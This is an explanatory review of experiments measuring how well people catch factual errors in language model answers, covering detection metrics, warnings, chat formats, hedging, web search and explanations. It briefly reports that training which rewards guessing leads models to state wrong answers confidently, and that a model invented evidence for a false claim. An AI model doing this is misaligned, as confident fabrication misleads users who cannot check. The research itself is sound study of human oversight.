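# How often people detect factual errors in language model answers: the experimental evidence

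## What counts as detecting an error, and how it is measured

People who ask a language model questions often have only their own judgment to tell them when an answer is wrong. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and medicine test that judgment by giving people answers that contain known errors and counting how many they catch. The counts depend a good deal on how a study defines an error and what it accepts as catching one.

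A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to a question or instruction (the prompt). Its false statements can read exactly like its true ones, and researchers call these hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns what plausible text looks like. Spelling follows regular patterns, so models rarely get it wrong, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, and a made-up date looks as plausible as the true one. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it largely by tests that give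 a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. In May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes models' confident tone partly to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer sure, fluent answers to hedged ones.

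### Kinds of error

A planted error is a false statement that researchers put into a model's answer so that they know where it is. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used hidden instructions to make a chatbot return either the right answer to a reasoning problem or a tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. Chance decided which version a participant got, so the two groups of trials differed only in whether the chatbot was right. Planting errors makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the mistakes that researchers find plausible may not be the ones that models make.

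A natural error is a false statement that the model produced on its own. These errors are already realistic, but researchers must first find them, and any they miss count as correct answers in the data. Natural errors probably also cluster on hard questions, where people would do badly without any model, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from the model's influence.

Errors also differ in what a reader would have to notice. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists who judged a model's answers about their own papers, and sorted the errors into 20 patterns under seven headings. Some errors were fabrications, such as invented technical terms or citations to nonexistent papers. Others distorted a real source, for example by reversing the order of events, or left out information. When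 the model was asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it, an expert called its answer accurate but incomplete because it omitted the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. The expert also noticed a chronological error that a model developer missed in the same answer.

A reader can catch a fabricated citation by searching for it and finding nothing, and can catch a distortion by opening the source. An omission is harder to notice because there is no false sentence to flag. Only someone who already knows the subject or reads the source in full is likely to notice it, and a study that counts flagged false statements will miss it. Readers can catch some other errors without looking anything up, because the answer contradicts the prompt. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned "2"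 or "3". A detection rate for one of these kinds of error is therefore a poor guide to the rates for the others.

### The basic rates

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, and flags 18 of the wrong answers and 7 of the 70 correct ones as errors.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error share | Wrong answers as a share of all answers | 30 of 100, or 30% |
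| Detection rate | Share of wrong answers that the person judges to be wrong | 18 of 30, or 60% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct answers that the person judges to be wrong | 7 of 70, or 10% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of all answers, right or wrong, that the person judges to be correct or adopts | 12 + 63 of 100, or 75% |
| Accuracy | Share of all judgments that are right | 18 + 63 of 100, or 81% |
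| Overreliance | Share of wrong answers that the person follows or accepts | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| Error recovery rate | Share of trials with wrong advice in which the person rejects it and gives the correct answer | Unknown from flags alone |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the most misleading. A second reviewer who accepts everything without reading it detects no errors but still scores 70%, only 11 points below the first. A third who flags everything has a perfect detection rate but an accuracy of 30%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and an acceptance rate means little without the error share.

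The error recovery rate is a stricter measure than the detection rate because the person has to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. Suppose the reviewer in the example answers all 100 questions before seeing the model's answers. Of the 30 questions the model got wrong, the reviewer initially answers 20 correctly, then keeps the right answer on 14 and switches to the model's wrong answer on 6. The reviewer initially answers the other 10 incorrectly, then accepts the model's answer on 6 and flags it on 4, finding the right answer to one of those 4. Detection is still 18 of 30, or 60%, but recovery is 15 of 30, or 50%.

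Shaw and Nave's data show the same gap between the rejection and recovery rates. They pooled three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems with optional help from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of trials, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%. The recovery rate was thus 19.7%, while the rejection rate was 26.8%. The two rates can differ widely on open questions, but they are equal on true-or-false questions because anyone who rejects a wrong answer there has the right one.

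### Overreliance and automation bias

Most researchers count any acceptance of an incorrect output as overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the usual definition, which also includes inappropriately handing a decision to an AI system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a stricter definition, which counts only cases where a person who was right at first changed the answer after receiving wrong AI advice. By the usual definition, the reviewer above overrelied in 12 of 30 cases, or 40%. The stricter definition applies only to the 20 cases where the reviewer's first answer was correct, and the reviewer overrelied in 6 of those, or 30%.

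The strict count is used because agreeing with a model doesn't show that the model influenced the person. Someone who already believed a falsehood before reading it in a model's answer was not swayed by the answer. For the same reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases in which the human and AI recommendations differ, as the probability that the decision-maker then chooses the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found competing definitions. When a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and ends up wrong, some definitions count the case as overreliance and others exclude it. The looser count is the relevant one for the practical question of how many errors readers miss, because readers also miss errors they already believed.

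Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. Shaw and Nave, who take the concept from Mosier and Skitka, associate it with errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Overreliance is an outcome researchers can count, and automation bias is one possible cause of it. For example, a person who accepts a false answer about a subject they know nothing about has overrelied, but not because of automation bias, since they had no evidence against the answer.

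### Sensitivity and response bias

One reviewer can detect more errors than another because they are better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or only because they are more inclined to call an answer wrong. Signal detection theory measures this ability and this inclination separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

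The theory assumes that each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader flags an answer when suspicion passes a certain threshold. With a flagged wrong answer as a "hit", the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out are:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

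c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, the reviewer's detection rate of 60% becomes 0.25, and the false-alarm rate of 10% becomes −1.28. So d' is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and c is −(0.25 − 1.28)/2 = 0.51.

The first number, d', measures sensitivity as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion that wrong answers arouse and the average that correct answers arouse. At zero, the person cannot tell the two apart. The second number, c, measures response bias as the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between the two averages. A positive value means that the person leans towards accepting answers, and a negative value means that the person leans towards flagging them. The reviewer in the example can tell correct answers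 from wrong ones moderately well but has to be fairly suspicious before flagging one. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the reviewer would catch about 78% of the wrong answers and flag about 22% of the correct ones. The reviewer would catch more errors than before, but overall accuracy would fall from 81% to 78%.

Separating sensitivity from response bias therefore matters for any attempt to improve detection. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, so remedies for declining sensitivity would not help. Similarly, a warning that makes people flag more of everything raises the detection rate without making them better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Researchers can distinguish a change in bias from a change in sensitivity only if they show people both correct and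 wrong answers. The entry on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the failure to test both as a surprisingly common mistake.

The formulas assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which researchers can test with graded ratings but not with simple right-or-wrong judgments. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z value, so researchers adjust them slightly, and this can affect the results when each person judges only a few answers. The sign of c needs checking in each study because some authors leave out the minus sign, and treating correct answers as the signal also reverses it.

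### Skepticism, verification and reliance

All of these measures record a person's final decision but not how the person reached it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides that process into skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources, and the paper distinguishes attempted from successful verification. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds may doubt the answer and book anyway, look up the policy and misread it, or ignore the chatbot without having found any mistake.

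In a review, Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies by whether they examined reliance, verification or skepticism. All 18 examined reliance. Six also examined verification and two also examined skepticism, while the other ten examined only reliance. Even when an experiment tried to provoke doubt or checking, the researchers often recorded only the final decision and inferred the steps before it. That inference is risky. The review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. In another of the 18, Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at telling good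 advice from bad, which looks more like a shift in response bias than a gain in sensitivity.

The review also distinguishes between doubt caused by something in the response, such as an inconsistency, and doubt caused by knowing that a type of content, such as citations or figures, is prone to errors. None of the 18 studies varied the type of content, so whether people check error-prone types more closely remains untested.

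### What each study design can show

| Design | What people do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating task | Judge whether each answer is correct | Detection and false alarms, and so d' and c | Whether people would question the answers unprompted |
| Comparison of explanations or sources | Judge or use answers with or without the addition | The effect of the addition | Sensitivity or bias, if all the answers are wrong |
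| Problem solving with a faulty assistant | Give their own answer after seeing advice | Overreliance and error recovery | Whether people noticed the error or just preferred their own answer |
| Timed task | Judge or solve under a deadline | The effect of the time limit | How long people choose to spend on checking |
| Simulation with professionals | Review output in their own field | Performance with relevant knowledge | The effect of real workload and consequences |
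| Observation of ordinary use | Carry on as usual | How often people question or check answers | The detection rate, unless researchers know which answers were wrong |

These designs differ in when people see the advice. In a two-step experiment, people answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure, and the strict count of overreliance requires it. But answering first makes people think about the question before they see any advice, which may make them less likely to be misled than in ordinary use. One-step experiments show the advice from the start. This is closer to ordinary use, but researchers can't distinguish people who were misled from those who were already mistaken.

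The measured rate can also depend on whether people have to seek the advice out. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people a ready-made "AI-generated answer" is no substitute for letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants with access to the assistant consulted it in slightly more than half of the trials, and the 73.2% rate of following wrong advice covers only trials in which they did. An experiment that shows everyone a wrong answer includes people who would not have asked for it, so its figure may be higher or lower.

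Most participants have been laypeople. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their knowledge. Many experiments also make wrong answers far more common than they are in everyday use, and people may be less watchful when errors are rare.

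## Experiments in which people rate the accuracy of answers, with and without web search

The most direct way to measure error detection is to show people a question with a model's answer and ask them how accurate the answer is. Most such studies mix correct and wrong answers.

### Large errors, small errors and warnings

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answer each question, and checked that the answers were correct. They then had the model rewrite each answer twice, once with a subtle fabrication and once with a glaring one. For example, the correct answer gave Napoleon's height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, the subtle fabrication gave it as 5 feet 4 inches, and the glaring one gave it as 7 feet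 2 inches.

The researchers recruited 419 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each person judged 18 answers, six of each type, so two-thirds were wrong. About half of the participants saw a tag on every answer, warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Everyone rated accuracy on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the two lowest points as "inaccurate", the middle one as "unsure" and the two highest as "accurate".

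| Type of answer | Judged inaccurate, no warning | Judged inaccurate, with warning | Judged accurate, no warning | Judged accurate, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.6% | 8.0% | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Slightly false | 25.3% | 31.8% | 50.1% | 45.8% |
| Grossly false | 48.4% | 57.4% | 27.3% | 22.7% |

Without a warning, people detected 25.3% of the slight errors and just under half of the gross ones. They called only 8.6% of the correct answers inaccurate, so they had some ability to tell even slightly false answers from correct ones. The paper describes the detection rates as near or below chance because two of the five scale points count as detection, so random clicking would score 40%, but people were not clicking at random. They missed errors because they believed most of what they read, including half of the slightly false answers.

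Participants' reasons for doubting an answer help explain the effect of error size. About 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% mentioned logical errors and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. Common sense is enough to reject the claim that Napoleon was seven feet tall, but only someone who knows his height or looks it up can catch an error of two and a half inches.

With the warning, detection rose by 6 to 9 percentage points while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 8%. The signal detection measure d', calculated from the group averages, rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for slight errors and from 1.32 to 1.59 for gross errors. Each gain shrinks to roughly 0.1 if "unsure" also counts as flagging an answer. The warning therefore seems to have made people somewhat better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, although they still missed more than two-thirds of the slight errors. Warnings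 attached to advice during problem solving, which a later section covers, have had less encouraging results.

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) found even weaker detection in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*. They took GPT-3.5 summaries of web passages and edited them by hand to make four versions of each answer, two correct and two wrong. The 96 participants, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, each rated answers to the same ten questions but saw only one version of each. One wrong answer recommended Penedès in Catalonia for a holiday of hiking and Malbec wine, although the region does not produce Malbec. The researchers describe the errors as isolated and easily detectable, but most ratings fell on the top two points of a four-point scale, and the paper concludes that people could not recognize the errors. Its results table is less clear-cut, since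 it gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of factual correctness on accuracy ratings, below the paper's threshold of 0.05, but no effect size. The effect also varied by question, so people may have noticed some errors and missed others.

In a second experiment, 27 workers read answers about contested subjects, such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. Some answers covered several viewpoints evenly, some mentioned several but developed only one, and some gave a single viewpoint. The workers noticed the difference and rated the one-sided answers as less diverse and less balanced. This is a partial exception to the rule that omissions are hard to notice. The questionnaire asked directly about diversity and balance, and most readers know that a controversy has more than one side even if they cannot say what the other side is. Readers have no such clue when an answer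 omits one of several engineering tests. The two experiments also used different questions and rating scales, so they do not show that omissions in general are easier to catch than false statements.

### The same errors in a chat and in an article

Other studies have varied how an answer is presented rather than its content. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, gave people short texts on general subjects such as appendicitis, Slovenia and the Titanic. Depending on the group, the same text was presented as a Wikipedia entry, a ChatGPT reply that typed itself out on the screen, or speech from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Half of each person's texts were partly inaccurate. In the first experiment, with 556 people, each inaccurate text contained two to four planted errors. Some errors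 contradicted the text around them, so people could catch them without outside knowledge. For example, one text correctly advised making loud noises on meeting a wolf, but gave the reason as avoiding the wolf's attention.

The researchers measured how much more credible people found the accurate texts than the inaccurate ones. In both experiments this gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia. For the typed chat, the gap did not differ significantly from the encyclopedia's in the first experiment (p = 0.21), but it was significantly smaller in the second (p = 0.03), which had 666 participants. Half of the participants in the second experiment saw versions without brand names. This made no difference, so the effect does not seem to depend on the reputation of ChatGPT or Wikipedia. People said that they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants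 in general, but they found particular texts more credible when the texts seemed to come from a chatbot or an assistant.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a clearer effect. Their 405 participants, mostly women and many of them students, read four short health texts in Polish, two true and two false. The false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. On a five-point credibility scale, the false texts averaged 2.17 when presented as an online article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The true texts averaged between 3.09 and 3.20 and did not differ significantly across formats. Compared with the article format, the chat format raised the credibility of only the false texts, which narrowed the gap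 between true and false from about 1.0 points to about 0.5.

The forum post misled people more than the chatbot did, so special trust in AI is unlikely to be the cause. A conversational format may contribute, but the formats also differed in other ways. The article had a photograph, and the forum post had a username that suggested health expertise. The study also tested only two false claims, both fairly extreme. People who often used language models and people who rarely did were equally inclined to believe the chatbot texts.

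In both studies, participants only looked at or listened to recordings and screenshots. Anderl and colleagues expect that a real conversation would strengthen the effect, because it would feel more like talking to someone, but neither study tested this.

### Contradictions, hedges and politeness

Showing readers several of a model's answers to the same question can also give them reason to doubt it, since a model that is guessing will often contradict itself. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. In a pilot, only about a fifth of people could name or guess the right answer, the United Kingdom. After giving their own answer, participants read one, two or three lightly edited passages from GPT-3.5, each naming either the United Kingdom or, wrongly, Germany. Across the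 14 combinations of passages, there were equal numbers of right and wrong passages.

People who saw contradictory passages thought less of the AI's abilities. They also scored higher on three comprehension questions, after the researchers adjusted for how many of the passages were right. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, where some participants went with the majority.

The counts of people who changed their minds suggest a more cautious reading. They cover people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of their passages.

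| First answer | Passages read | Switched to the passages' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Right | Two wrong, one right | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Wrong | All right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Wrong | Two right, one wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |

Contradiction reduced switches from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong answers to right ones by about the same amount. This fits a general loss of trust better than an improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The numbers are small, and the 95% figure for wrong passages probably overstates how many people were persuaded, because the final question asked for the main answer in the passages. Some participants may have reported what they had read rather than what they believed.

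Another possible signal is the model's own confidence. When a model chooses between answers, it assigns each a probability, which users normally do not see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with readers' confidence in the answers, using errors the models had made themselves. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which left 45% of GPT-3.5's answers wrong, 50% of PaLM 2's and 37% of GPT-4o mini's. The 301 participants, all living in the United States, read the model's explanation of each answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Each person judged 40 questions, according to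 UC Irvine (2025), where the research took place.

The researchers measured two gaps between a model and its readers. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matches the true chance that an answer is correct. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they were less well calibrated than the models, overestimating how often the answers were right. Their estimates also separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

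In a second experiment, the explanations opened with a phrase expressing low, medium or high confidence, such as "I am not sure the answer is A". Readers followed these cues closely, and both gaps narrowed when the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. Hedging helped people detect errors because it indicated which answers were likely to be wrong, which the general warning in the TruthfulQA study could not do. Hedging on correct answers instead would presumably mislead readers just as effectively.

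The approach is also limited by how well a model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies that measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of the paper's examples, a model withholding its doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Readers whose confidence in each answer exactly matched the model's would face the same limits.

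A chatbot's tone may also affect how often people detect its errors. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave 196 students, 125 of them at a military academy, a quiz of 30 difficult multiple-choice questions. One group had help from a neutral simulated chatbot, another from a polite one, and a third had no help. The researchers had prepared the chatbot's answers with ChatGPT and Claude, and nine of the 30 were wrong. One credited the design of Hearst Castle to an invented Italian immigrant instead of the architect Julia Morgan. Each false answer matched one of the quiz options, so choosing that option showed that the student had relied on the error. The task was therefore closer to problem solving than to pure rating, although students also rated the quality of every reply.

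A signal detection analysis found that students with the polite chatbot were modestly more sensitive to its errors. They also had a more conservative response bias, which in this paper means that they were less ready to rely on the chatbot. The researchers had predicted the change in bias, reasoning that a neutral tone can seem slightly rude and undermine people's confidence in their own knowledge, which makes them lean on the machine. But the polite version of the Hearst Castle falsehood ended by remarking that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry", which also hints at doubt. If other false answers picked up similar phrases when the researchers had a chatbot rewrite them, hedging could be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Students also learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could discover the chatbot's unreliability as they went along, which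 users rarely can.

### What web search adds

In the studies described so far, participants had to judge answers from the text itself and what they already knew. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people rate answers that they can check against Google results. They again took questions from TruthfulQA and prepared correct, slightly false and grossly false answers, this time with GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each of 560 people in the United States rated nine answers, six of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. A third had to run a Google search themselves, using a ready-made query that they could edit, and upload a screenshot of the results. The table gives average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

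| Type of answer | No search | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Grossly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers by about 0.2 to 0.4 points without lowering the ratings of correct ones. The gap between correct and slightly false answers roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Only people who searched for themselves gave correct answers higher ratings. The researchers could not attribute this to better search results, because the two groups' results were about equally relevant and accurate. They suggest that people distrust evidence that a system offers for its own answers.

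Even with the evidence in front of them, people on average still rated slightly false answers above the midpoint of the scale, on the "accurate" side. A search result that confirms most of an answer may reassure a reader who does not compare every detail. Searching also made people more confident in their judgments of correct answers, but confidence about slightly false answers did not differ reliably between the groups.

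The group without search can be compared with the no-warning group in the 2024 experiment, which rated similar material on the same scale. Correct answers scored about 4.0 in both groups, but slightly false answers averaged 3.66 in the later study, compared with about 3.3 in the earlier one, and grossly false answers averaged 3.01, compared with about 2.6. The newer models may have written more believable falsehoods, but the researchers also changed the models' instructions and recruited different people, so the comparison is weak evidence of this at most.

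A much smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong (2025) had 15 people aged 22 to 27 judge 30 answers from GPT-3.5 about Alzheimer's disease, only two of which were wrong. Participants first judged each answer from their own knowledge, then again beside ten Google results they could open. They could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "I'm not sure", and the researchers counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection.

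People accepted 77% of the correct answers with search and 70% without it. (The paper's introduction gives 70% as the share of incorrect answers that people identified, but its results show that the figure refers to correct ones.) With search, people also rejected fewer wrong answers, an average of 0.53 out of two (27%) instead of 1.00 (50%), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The rise in acceptance of both right and wrong answers looks like a shift in response bias.

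One of the two wrong answers said that people have, in rare cases, recovered from Alzheimer's, and the other said that tremor is common in the disease. Before searching, only three participants called the first answer incorrect and nobody called the second incorrect, so the other 12 rejections must have been "not sure" responses. Participants had thus firmly detected few errors before searching, and search probably turned much of their doubt into acceptance. For the tremor question, the search results mentioned Parkinson's disease, in which tremor is typical, without making clear that Alzheimer's is different.

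The study was small, and everyone judged the answers without search first, so any effect of search is mixed up with the effect of seeing the same claims twice. Repetition alone tends to make statements seem truer, as Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero note in discussing earlier research. Time and click records suggest that people differed in how they used the search results. The average time per answer rose from 39 to 82 seconds with search, and people who opened more links accepted fewer of the wrong answers. This doesn't prove that opening links helped, since more careful people may do both.

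#### When search results are irrelevant or mixed

The two studies' findings may differ because of what the searches returned. In the larger study, about 92% of search results were relevant and 91% contained at least one correct answer. These were nearly ideal conditions for search, and Nahar and colleagues suggest future research on irrelevant or inaccurate results. In the Alzheimer's study, the search results for the two wrong answers were ambiguous, but the researchers did not deliberately vary the quality of the results. Neither experiment can therefore show how much good search results help compared with bad ones.

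Research on other kinds of falsehood suggests that poor search results can make people's judgments worse. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a finding by Aslett and colleagues that searching online to check a false news story can increase belief in it, mainly because people rely on lower-quality sources. They also cite later work in which people who searched using the story's wording tended to get worse results and to trust the story more. Nahar and colleagues cite a similar finding by Zhang and colleagues that people who see inaccurate search results sometimes make worse decisions than they would have made without searching.

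This matters for checking a model's answers because a reader can search for either the original question or a name or claim from the answer. The original question is a fairly neutral query, and it produced the search results supplied in the 2025 experiment. A query taken from the answer may repeat the answer's error. None of these studies compared the two kinds of search for language model answers. Searching for the claim might even work better when a name is completely invented, such as that of the supposed designer of Hearst Castle, because the search should find nothing.

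### What a rating task can and cannot show

Rating tasks are good for comparing conditions. Everyone judges the same answers, and researchers randomly assign who sees a warning or a chat window, so a difference between groups is hard to attribute to anything but the condition. The absolute detection rates are less trustworthy, because participants are asked to look for errors, and rating several answers in a row keeps accuracy on their minds.

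In the 2024 TruthfulQA experiment, participants could click "like", "dislike" or "share" under each answer before rating its accuracy, which gives some idea of how people respond when they aren't asked to judge. Without the warning, they liked 55% of the slightly false answers and 36% of the grossly false ones. The warning lowered accuracy ratings for false answers and increased dislikes, but it did not significantly change how often people liked or shared them. Evidently, recognizing that an answer is doubtful does not always stop people from sharing it. The clicks are an imperfect measure of unprompted behaviour, because participants knew after the first answer that an accuracy question would follow.

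In the first experiment by Anderl and colleagues, 44 of the 600 people recruited, or about 7%, admitted afterwards that they had chosen to look up the information online, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Paid participants want to finish quickly, and these had no personal stake in Slovenia or appendicitis, so people with a real question may check more often. They may also know more about the subject, or want a particular answer to be true.

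The mix of answers is also artificial. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong in both TruthfulQA experiments, and about half were wrong in several others. Readers who have just seen a blatant error, such as a seven-foot Napoleon, have good reason to distrust the next answer, so frequent and blatant errors probably raise detection of subtle ones. The Alzheimer's study's error share of 7% is closer to everyday use, but two wrong answers are too few for a reliable detection rate. Several of the other studies report only average ratings of accuracy or credibility. These can't be converted into detection rates, because an average of 3.4 could come from mildly convinced readers or from a mixture of believers and sceptics.

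None of the model-written answers in these studies came from a model released after 2024, and the 2026 health study used texts prepared for the experiment. The models' age may matter little for planted errors, because researchers choose how large to make them. The detection rates for natural errors are more likely to be out of date. As models improve, they make fewer of the large mistakes that people catch most easily. If the remaining errors are mostly small, people may detect a smaller share of them, even though they see fewer errors overall.

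## Experiments that add an explanation or a source to the answer

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many add links or quoted passages. These additions give readers more to check, which could help them catch errors, but also more reason to believe a wrong answer. Several experiments have tested which effect is stronger by varying the material that comes with an answer.

### Explanations compared with retrieved passages

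Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a collection of claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved for each claim. A third saw a verdict and a short explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote using the same paragraphs. A fourth saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim, side by side. A fifth saw both the paragraphs and the third group's explanations.

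On average, people were about as accurate with the explanation as with the paragraphs, and much faster. Their accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 minute with the explanation. However, GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and on those claims the explanation made people less accurate.

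| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Case for and case against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Since the claims were either true or false, the 35% is also the share of wrong verdicts that people detected. They went along with the other 65%. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted it.

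Showing both sides raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% where GPT-3.5 was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Readers now had to choose between two arguments, and GPT-3.5 could write a good argument for the wrong side. For example, it invented evidence for the false claim that Joe Torre, who ranks fifth in career wins among baseball managers, ranks third. Adding the paragraphs to the one-sided explanation raised accuracy on the wrong verdicts to only 43%, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone, even though people took 2.7 minutes per claim and evidently read at least some of the paragraphs.

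The experiment had only 16 people in each group. It also can't separate the effect of GPT-3.5's reasons from the effect of its verdict, because the people who saw only paragraphs never saw the verdict. The errors were natural ones and clustered on hard claims. When the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, which helps explain why people who read only the paragraphs also did poorly on the claims it got wrong.

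### Checking facts that a model extracted from an article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to office work, in which people check details that a model has extracted from a document. They gave 162 US adults 15 answers each, five about each of three articles on threatened animals. The five answers covered the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, had extracted all of these correctly, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong versions. One planted error moved a study from Scotland to Canada, and another replaced its motion-activated cameras with drones. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

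A third of the participants could read the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation from the model.

| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
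| Detection rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct. Irons and colleagues report that this group did significantly worse than both others on the wrong answers, but they give the rates only in a chart. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), so that result alone might suggest that explanations save time with little loss of accuracy.

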